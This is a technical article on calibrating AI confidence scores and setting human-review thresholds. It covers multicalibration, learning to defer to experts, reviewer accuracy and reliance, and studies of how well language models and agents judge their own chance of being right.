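The more finely a team divides its cases, the more the algorithm adjusts scores to fit chance variation. Suppose a score of 0.90 is exactly right in every cell, and the team splits its labelled cases into cells of 25. By chance, the observed share right in a cell will typically be about 6 points away from 90%. If the algorithm shifts every cell to its observed share, the squared error falls by an average of 0.09/25, or 0.0036, on the labelled cases and rises by the same amount on new cases. With 384 cases per cell, the increase on new cases is only about 0.0002.

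Minorities are most exposed to this problem. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) divided American census records into cells of people who were identical on every recorded variable. Of the non-white people, 37% were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. Standard methods merge small cells into larger ones, which makes predictions more stable but can hide how a minority differs from the majority.

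A compromise is to move a small cell's score only part of the way towards its observed accuracy. O'Neill and Costello describe a classical formula, the rule of succession, which estimates a probability as (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2) after *K* successes in *N* cases. Three right readings out of three give 0.80, and 100 out of 100 give 0.99. The formula pulls estimates towards 0.5, which is a poor starting point when the existing score is 0.90. Adding imaginary cases whose accuracy matches the existing score pulls estimates towards that score instead. If 20 of 25 readings scored 0.90 are right, adding 50 imaginary cases with 90% accuracy gives 65/75, so the new score is 0.87 rather than the observed 0.80.

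Detommaso and colleagues enlarge each cell from the cases in a group with a score of exactly *p* to all the group's cases with scores of *p* or higher, or of *p* or lower. Under mild conditions, being right on average in all these larger sets is equivalent to perfect multicalibration. This suits a review policy well because a group's cases at or above the threshold are the ones the system handles alone.

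MCGrad has two main safeguards. It stops as soon as another round would increase the error on held-out cases, which can mean making no correction. It also requires the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) in each leaf of a tree to be at least 20, where *p* is a case's current score. A leaf therefore needs 80 cases if their scores are 0.50, about 220 if they are 0.90, and about 2,000 if they are 0.99. The larger minimum at high scores keeps a few lucky cases from pushing the score to nearly 1.

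### When errors are rare

A tolerance of a few points also allows larger relative errors at low scores than at high ones. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, give the example of a medical model with a tolerance of 5 points. The true risk may be 0.85 when the model predicts 0.90, an error of about 6%, or 0.25 when it predicts 0.30, an error of 20%. Predictions for lower-risk groups can therefore be much further off in relative terms, and doctors may learn to distrust the model for those groups.

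*Proportional multicalibration* therefore limits the gap to a fraction *α* of the observed rate in each cell. The algorithm differs from ordinary multicalibration only in the test that triggers a shift. La Cava and colleagues tried it on about 174,000 emergency-department records, predicting which patients would be admitted to hospital. Admission rates ranged from 10% for Hispanic women to 87% for men of unknown ethnicity. The method reduced the largest relative error by 40% for logistic regression and by 79% for random forests, and changed the AUROC by less than 0.1%. In 100 trials, it achieved the smallest relative error 72 times, compared with 27 for ordinary multicalibration.

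For a confidence score, the error rate is the rate that matters. At a threshold of 0.98, where an error is as bad as 50 reviews, a gap of one point raises the error rate from an expected 2% to 3%, so leaving a case unreviewed becomes as bad as 1.5 reviews instead of one. The same gap matters little at a threshold of 0.75. A team with a high threshold should therefore apply the proportional version to the probability of an error. If applied to the probability of being right, it would hardly differ from the ordinary version.

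This takes more cases when errors are rare. The 384 cases per cell are enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within 3 percentage points, which is 30% of its value. Estimating a 2% error rate with the same relative precision takes about 2,100 cases, or 42,000 for 20 groups. The algorithm of La Cava and colleagues also skips any cell whose observed rate is below a chosen minimum, so the cells with the lowest error rates may get no correction.

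### What the repair has achieved in practice

In the first large comparison, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On tabular data, such as census and credit records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in the groups too, and multicalibration helped them little or not at all. It did help badly calibrated models, but isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, often helped nearly as much. The table shows a smoothed version of the expected calibration error in the worst group.

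| Data and model | No repair | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health survey, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Health survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On images and text, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. But it required trying many settings, and it used labelled data that could otherwise have trained the model. On the product reviews, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. On the health survey, the repaired results were identical for all six types of model, possibly because the best setting used all the training data for the repair and left none for the model.

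These results are now mostly of historical interest. The largest model had 90 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and the algorithms had few safeguards against overfitting. MCGrad has since done much better, also on tabular data. Tax and colleagues measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large number of groups, using 11 public datasets. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On short lists of groups that the older algorithm received and MCGrad did not, the reductions were 54% and 36%.

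The production evidence is stronger in one respect because it comes from live use. Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models by sending part of the real traffic to each version. MCGrad was significantly better on 24 and replaced the existing version. On another platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods.

| | 120 models | 65 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
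| Models with a lower expected calibration error | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in that error | −54% | −58% |
| Change at the 90th percentile (one in ten did this badly or worse) | +8% | +26% |

Tax and colleagues examined some of the bad results and found that most came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as drawing training and test cases from different populations. Early stopping can't protect against that mismatch, because it relies on cases held out from the training data.

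The production figures show that the repair is practical at a very large scale and usually improves a model. However, they measure performance over all cases, not calibration within groups, so the evidence that it helps the worst-served groups comes only from the public datasets. Tax and colleagues also report that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered, which is a practical argument for naming features instead of groups.

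The largest test in medicine is by Barda and colleagues (2021), and is described in the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. They recalibrated two established risk models, one for cardiovascular disease and one for bone fractures, each on the records of more than a million patients from the Israeli health organisation Clalit. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 patients in each. If 2% of patients have the outcome, a group of 5,000 contains about 100 events, the recommended minimum for estimating an intercept and slope. They tested the corrected models on 30% of the patients, whose records the algorithm had not used, but these patients came from the same population, so the test can't show whether the correction would work at another institution.

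The algorithm can also work without individual outcomes. Early in the pandemic, when suitable patient records weren't available, *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used a multicalibration algorithm to adjust an existing model until its predictions matched the published death rates for each age group and sex. Published rates can correct only the average in each group, so this achieves multiaccuracy rather than full multicalibration.

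Sometimes a much simpler repair than multicalibration is enough. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that correcting the intercept and slope for all patients together improved calibration both overall and across patient subgroups. This takes far fewer labels, so a team should try it first and then measure which groups are still miscalibrated.

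A question typed to a language model doesn't come with recorded attributes, so Detommaso and colleagues create groups in two ways. They cluster questions with similar content, and they have the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerns mathematics. The model's answers don't have to be correct, because "questions that the model labels as mathematics" is a usable group as long as the labels are available before the decision. In their experiments on question answering, scores repaired with these groups were more accurate and better calibrated than those from existing methods.

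Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, add groups based on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They first multicalibrated a score by topic for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Among its answers about computer security with scores between 0.70 and 0.80, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the score looks well calibrated. But only 50.0% were right when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it did not, even though the average score was about 76% in both cases. At a review threshold of 0.70, a team would want people to check the answers whose reasoning included several plausible options, but the topic alone can't identify them.

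On four benchmarks, adding the reasoning groups reduced the squared error on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0%, and calibration within topics stayed about as good. But Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups can lower the squared error only if the new groups carry information about the score's mistakes that the existing groups lack.

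## Accounting for the reviewer's own accuracy

Reviewers make mistakes too, which the rules so far don't account for. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the program matched the expert panel's occupation codes more often than the ordinary manual process did. A policy therefore has to be based on how the model compares with the person who would take over, not with a perfect answer.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is right on a case and *q* the probability that the reviewer would be. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ, as before. If a person decides, it is *c*ᵣ + (1 − *q*) × *c*ₑ. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

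*q* − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₑ > *p*.

A perfect reviewer has *q* = 1, which gives the earlier threshold. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when there is no penalty for asking, the best policy is to defer to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

In two example cases, the model's confidence is 0.80. If an error is as bad as 10 reviews, asking for one review is as bad as a 0.10 increase in the probability of error.

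| | Reviewer right 95% of the time | Reviewer right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer's probability less the cost of asking | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Cost if the system acts alone, in reviews | 2 | 2 |
| Cost if the person decides, in reviews | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cheaper choice | Hand over | Act alone |

The perfect-reviewer threshold of 0.90 would send both cases to a person, for a total loss equal to 5.5 reviews instead of 3.5. Using the reviewer's average accuracy of 82.5% lowers the threshold to 0.725, after subtracting 0.10 for the review. The system would then act alone on both cases, for a loss of 4, which is still higher than 3.5.

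If a reviewer is equally accurate on every case, one threshold is still enough, such as 0.85 for a reviewer who is always 95% likely to be right. If the reviewer's accuracy varies, no threshold on the model's confidence alone gives the correct choice in both of the table's cases. The bureau's tuned threshold accounts for coders' mistakes overall, but not for how their accuracy varies from case to case.

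### Two probabilities on the same cases

The rule needs two calibrated probabilities, and checking each one separately is not enough. Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 1,000 outputs and is right on 800 of them. The reviewer's estimated accuracy is 0.95 on half of these outputs and 0.70 on the other half, and both estimates are also exactly right. The rule sends the half with the 0.95 estimate to the reviewer.

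But cases that are easy for people are often easy for the model too. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second. If the model acts alone on a case in the first half, the average loss is equivalent to 1 review, compared with 1.5 if it hands the case over. The rule wastes the equivalent of 250 reviews, although both scores are moderately calibrated. To avoid this, the model's score must be calibrated among cases with the same estimate for the reviewer, and the reviewer's estimate must be calibrated among cases with the same model score.

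To check this, a team needs cases with the model's output, the reviewer's answer and a trusted correct answer. It can then split the cases by whether the rule would send them to the reviewer. The reviewer's accuracy should exceed the model's by at least the cost of asking in the cases that would be sent, but not in the rest.

### Learning to defer

Training a system to make this comparison is called *learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018. A simple approach trains the model first, then trains a second model to predict the probability that the expert will be right. The system hands the case to the expert when that probability is higher than the first model's confidence.

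Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model then learns without regard to the expert. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the model can only draw straight boundaries. A model trained on all the cases fits neither group well, but one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

Their method adds an extra output, "defer", to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the right answer on every example, and it also rewards "defer" whenever the expert got that example right. The outputs must add up to 1. With ideal training, the "defer" output equals *q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the probability that the expert is right, and the output for the most likely answer equals *p*/(1 + *q*), where *p* is the probability that this answer is right. Both have the same denominator,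 so the larger output shows whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right.

A team that wants *q* itself has to reverse the formula, which gives *q* = *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the "defer" output. An output of 0.45 gives 0.82, but 0.60 gives 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, and training does not keep *d* below one half. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) tested how often the estimate of *q* exceeds 1 on small photographs in ten categories. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

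Such a value can still lead to the right choice when there is no penalty for asking, because only the order of the outputs matters. But it is useless for subtracting a new penalty for asking or forecasting reviewers' errors. Verma and Nalisnick instead give each answer its own yes-or-no output, with another for whether the expert is correct. This reduced the expected calibration error of *q* from 7.58% (with impossible values cut to 1) to 3.01%, and accuracy was as good or better.

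*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the fault lay in the symmetry of the training loss, not in making the outputs add up to 1, and gave a corrected loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which covers choices among several experts, notes that several earlier losses are not guaranteed to find an error-free combination of model and deferral rule even when one is available.

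Much of this evidence comes from simulated experts. In Verma and Nalisnick's test on skin lesions, the "expert" was another neural network with an accuracy of 74%. Simulated experts don't get tired or change their answers when they learn that a model passed them the case. A team that buys a finished model also can't use joint training, but it can still use the older approach with two separate scores if it checks the reviewer's score as carefully as the model's.

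### Testing whether people add information

A person can be less accurate than a model and still know something that the model doesn't. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for such knowledge among cases that algorithms can't tell apart. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of algorithms, such as all small decision trees.
2. Divide the cases into subsets within which no algorithm in the class has more than a slight relationship with the outcome. A multicalibration algorithm can find such subsets.
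3. Within each subset, test whether the human judgement is related to the outcome. If it is, use it to predict the outcome there.

The size of the gain depends on the covariance between the human judgement and the outcome, which is zero if they have no linear relationship. Within each subset, a linear prediction from the judgement has a lower squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least 4 × covariance² minus a small allowance for imperfect subsets.

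Alur and colleagues applied this to eight algorithms that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They used the majority vote of five radiologists as the right answer for each of 500 X-rays, and compared the algorithms with three other radiologists. Overall, neither the algorithms nor the radiologists were clearly better. But all eight algorithms answered "yes" for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so their answers did not help identify which of these patients were healthy. The published rates imply the following counts.

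| | Right on the 106 with the condition | Right on the 42 without it | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 (72%) |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 (72%) |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 (66%) |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 (72%) |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperform the algorithms on this subset. The radiologists do score higher on the paper's measure, a correlation coefficient that is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time, but they are hardly more accurate. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, handing these patients to the radiologists would prevent at most one error, which can't justify 148 reviews.

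The radiologists' answers are still useful as evidence. When radiologist 1 said "yes", 79% of the patients had the condition, compared with 49% when the answer was "no". Suppose a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed case. Labelling everyone "yes" then does as much harm as 84 missed cases, while following radiologist 1 reduces the harm to 65. Whether that reduction justifies the reviews depends on how serious a missed case is.

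In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether they had succeeded. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of guessers. But people's guesses were still related to the outcome within every subset that small decision trees couldn't divide further. Combining the guesses with the algorithm's predictions can use this information, which a rule that always picks the more accurate of the two would ignore. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops the same test as a guide to whether to automate a task.

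For a review policy, the test is most useful among cases with the same score in the same group. If reviewers' answers on those cases are unrelated to the outcome, their time is better spent on other cases. The method assumes that new cases come from the same population as earlier ones, and suitable subsets can be hard to find for complex classes of algorithms.

### When the reviewer sees the score

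Many systems show reviewers the model's confidence, and most people reasonably trust a high score more than a low one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this pattern of trust can prevent good decisions even when the score is perfectly calibrated. In the invented example below, each cell has 100 outputs, and the rows show what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

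| Share right | Scored 0.60 | Scored 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer doubtful | 72% | 62% |
| Reviewer confident | 48% | 98% |
| Both | 60% | 80% |

The score exactly matches the share of right outputs in each column, and the reviewer's own confidence is informative too, since 73% of the outputs in the confident row are right, compared with 67% in the doubtful row. Suppose accepting a wrong output is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, so the reviewer should accept outputs that are at least two-thirds likely to be right. The best policy then accepts outputs the reviewer doubts if they are scored 0.60 and rejects them if they are scored 0.80, which a reviewer who trusts higher scores more would not do.

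The problem disappears if the share of right outputs never falls when the score and the reviewer's confidence both rise or stay the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this *human-alignment*. They prove that multicalibration achieves it if the groups are the levels of the reviewer's confidence. In the example, outputs would get new scores of 0.72 and 0.62 where the reviewer is doubtful, and 0.48 and 0.98 where the reviewer is confident. The levels don't overlap, so a team can recalibrate the score within each one, but the reviewer has to record a judgement before seeing the score.

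They examined existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes with help from a model. On all four tasks, people did better with the model's advice than without it, but they did better than the model alone only on the cities task, where alignment was almost perfect. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that alignment was the reason, and the paper urges caution too.

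*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's calibrated confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was poor, participants in the well-aligned groups made the best available final guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

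But those groups had also seen different evidence, so the score's alignment may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner comparison kept the selection of cards the same and multicalibrated the score on participants' confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants made the best guess only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been good and weak when it had been poor.

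Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a model. Someone with 4 levels of confidence who sees 100 possible scores would otherwise have 400 combinations to learn about, but with perfect alignment they need only one cutoff for each level. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that this lowers losses during learning. They also simulated learners on data from two earlier studies and found that assuming alignment can help even when it is imperfect.

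The best score to show also depends on its purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had novices practice with an AI that was about 94% accurate and displayed its probabilities in one of three ways, then tested the novices without the AI. The displays best calibrated to the model were not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves.

### What people do after a handover

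Studies often measure reviewers' accuracy without any AI and assume that it stays the same when a model abstains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three.

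Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the second group saw this message.

| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
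| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown, almost all wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Told that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain part of the difference.

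Clinicians who had never used such tools had a missed-treatment rate 13 percentage points higher after a handover than without AI, while the increase was 2 points for those who had used them. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the experienced group was small and differed in other ways, such as having more physicians.

A shift of this size can reverse a decision. If the model's confidence is 0.50 and asking costs 0.10, a reviewer with 62% accuracy should take the case and one with 55% accuracy should not. *q* therefore has to be measured with people using the actual system, including the same on-screen messages. The study also gives a reason to hide a doubtful prediction instead of asking a person to approve it, though hiding it did not restore the clinicians' original performance.

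### Scoring the whole system

Evaluations of a review policy should count reviewers' mistakes in the result. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *READY or Not*, which describes a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use. Its measure of reliability is

coverage × accuracy of unreviewed cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed cases.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. For each system, they chose a review threshold using half of the cases, then used the other half to check whether they could be 95% confident that reliability was at least 76%. No clinician reviewed the cases, so they assumed that reviews would be right 90% of the time.

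The table shows three of the systems. The accuracy of unreviewed cases and the column for 70% accurate reviewers follow from the published figures. The last column is the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system would still pass.

| System | Share reviewed | Accuracy of unreviewed cases | Reliability, reviewers 90% right | Reliability, reviewers 70% right | Reviewer accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
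| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% | 79.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 72% | 79.6% | 71.3% | 89.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review (72.5% and 72.8% on the first half), but Sonnet 5's scores ranked its outputs better. It therefore needed fewer reviews and could work with less accurate reviewers. GPT-5.6-Luna passed, but it would fail if reviewers were right 88% of the time instead of 90%.

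The assumed reviewer accuracy of 90% also limits reliability to 90%, however many cases people review, because accuracy on unreviewed cases was below 90% at every threshold. A constant 90% is probably too generous, because the policy sends people the cases that were hard for the model. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may change with the threshold.

A team can test its reviewers' accuracy against the last column. If a second panel checks 100 reviewed cases and finds that the reviewers got 80 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 71% to 87%. That range is narrow enough to settle the question for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

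### Workload and reliance

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how many cases the policy sends them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. The paper criticises earlier methods for assuming that experts' accuracy never changes, and includes their current workload in the decision to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in which language models pass cases to overloaded experts and the system learns everyone's accuracy from delayed and incomplete feedback.

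Adding reviews can tire a reviewer and make them less accurate on other cases. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time with 100 cases a day and 84% with 200. The team raises the threshold, which adds 100 cases on which the model is right 80% of the time. If the team assumes the reviewer will still be right 90% of the time, it expects 10 fewer errors. At 84%, the reviewer prevents only 4 errors on the new cases and makes 6 more on the original ones, so the total rises by 2. The team should measure accuracy at the workload that the new threshold would create.

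A review is also worth less when the reviewer relies on the model. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer in a share *r* of cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, the reviewer's advantage over the model shrinks from *q* − *p* to (1 − *r*) × (*q* − *p*). In the first example of this section, the reviewer was right 95% of the time and the model 80%, an advantage of 0.15. If the cost of asking is 0.10, reviews stop being worthwhile once the reviewer accepts more than a third of the answers unchecked.

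A team can measure reliance by adding cases with known answers to the ordinary review queue, some with a right model output and some with a wrong one. If reviewers correct a share *k* of the wrong outputs and spoil a share *s* of the right ones, their accuracy is

*q* = *p* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *k*.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If reviewers correct 60% of its wrong outputs and spoil 2% of its right ones, they are right 90.4% of the time, which is just enough to justify asking them. If they correct only half of the wrong outputs, their accuracy is 88.4%, and the system should act alone.

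## Using confidence that a language model reports about itself

The injury-coding program gives a probability for every code it proposes. A language model that writes free text can give several confidence scores for the same answer. These scores often differ, so a team has to choose one before checking anything else.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these **token probabilities** gives the probability of the whole answer. Taking the *T*-th root of that product, where *T* is the number of tokens, makes short and long answers comparable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that token probabilities are the only confidence signal a model produces without being asked. Many commercial services don't reveal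 them to customers, though.

Any model can give a **stated number** when asked ("How likely is your answer to be right, from 0 to 100?"), but the number depends on how the question is worded.

To measure **agreement between samples**, the software asks the model the same question several times. If 7 of 10 answers agree, the score is 0.7. The software has to treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and ten samples take ten times as much compute as one.

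A **separate predictor** is a second model trained on labelled past answers to predict which answers are likely to be wrong. Its input can be the text of the answer or the first model's internal features.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three of these sources in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that they had trained to answer questions from a set of paragraphs. The first figure in each pair is the AUROC, which measures ranking, and the second is the expected calibration error.

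| Source of the score | Questions like those in training | Six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated number | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 |
| Separate language model | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Simple predictor on internal features | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.38 |

The confidence the model stated was useless for choosing what to review. Token probabilities ranked the answers best but were far too high, because the model had usually reached an answer in its written reasoning before giving it. The separate predictor's calibration error was low on familiar kinds of questions but more than tripled on new ones.

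### Stated confidence on single questions

Newer and larger models do better than this, at least on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

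The paper treats a lower Brier score as better calibration, but higher accuracy also lowers the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so reporting a constant confidence of 0.827 would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, compared with the 0.208 that a constant confidence of 0.705 would have given. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's did.

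A model that does well on such a test may still do badly on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions that they answered as agents. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, which implies about 2 errors, but 21 were wrong. If an error is as bad as 10 reviews, leaving one of these answers unreviewed is, on average, as bad as 1.7 reviews. It would be hard to choose a higher threshold because almost all the scores are close together near the top of the scale. Claude Fable 5's scores were more spread out.

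Buyers will seldom find calibration results in a developer's documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

The clearest case of a confidence score that ranks well but is far too high comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly worded, which left 87. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would settle 54 of these, but it settled 9, with proofs checked by computer.

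| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% every time, but the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. Someone with computing time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose them by rank and ignore the probabilities themselves. With only nine successes, though, the AUROC is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.91.

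Selecting the list by high scores probably made the overconfidence worse. When scores contain random error, picking the highest ones tends to favor items whose scores are too high by chance. A review policy that leaves the highest-scoring cases unreviewed makes the same kind of selection, which is another reason to check calibration on those cases in particular.

### What changes when an agent takes many steps

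An agent works through a task in steps, such as searching files, editing code and running commands. A reviewer usually wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, and accurate scores for the steps don't settle that. For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

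If two steps each have a 0.90 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.81 if they are independent and 0.855 if their correlation is 0.5. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations between steps in a simulated household where agents carry out chores, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the reliability of long runs. Both calculations also assume that a failed step ruins the task, but many agents can notice a failure and try again.

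Combining step scores can also produce a number that only looks informative. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied GPT-5.1's step scores together and got an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 on the same household tasks. Replacing every score with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and each extra factor below 1 makes a product smaller, so the combined score mostly reflected the number of steps. (The paper defines the combined score as a geometric mean, but the results with random numbers fit a plain product.) A team that tests an agent's confidence should therefore compare it with the number of steps taken. Lin and colleagues made that comparison with four models, and stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step count.

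The alternative is to ask the agent directly about the whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems that require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, during it, or after reading the finished code.

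| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after the work, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were much too confident, and here they also ranked the tasks poorly. Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing agent's confidence. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, although they go in the same direction for all three models.

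Telling the second agent to find bugs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but more than doubled the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates equally for good and bad solutions, and Platt scaling reduced the error much further, to 0.01. But recalibration does not change the AUROC, which was 0.58. The corrected scores would mostly be near 35%, so with a threshold of 0.90, a person would still have to review nearly every task.

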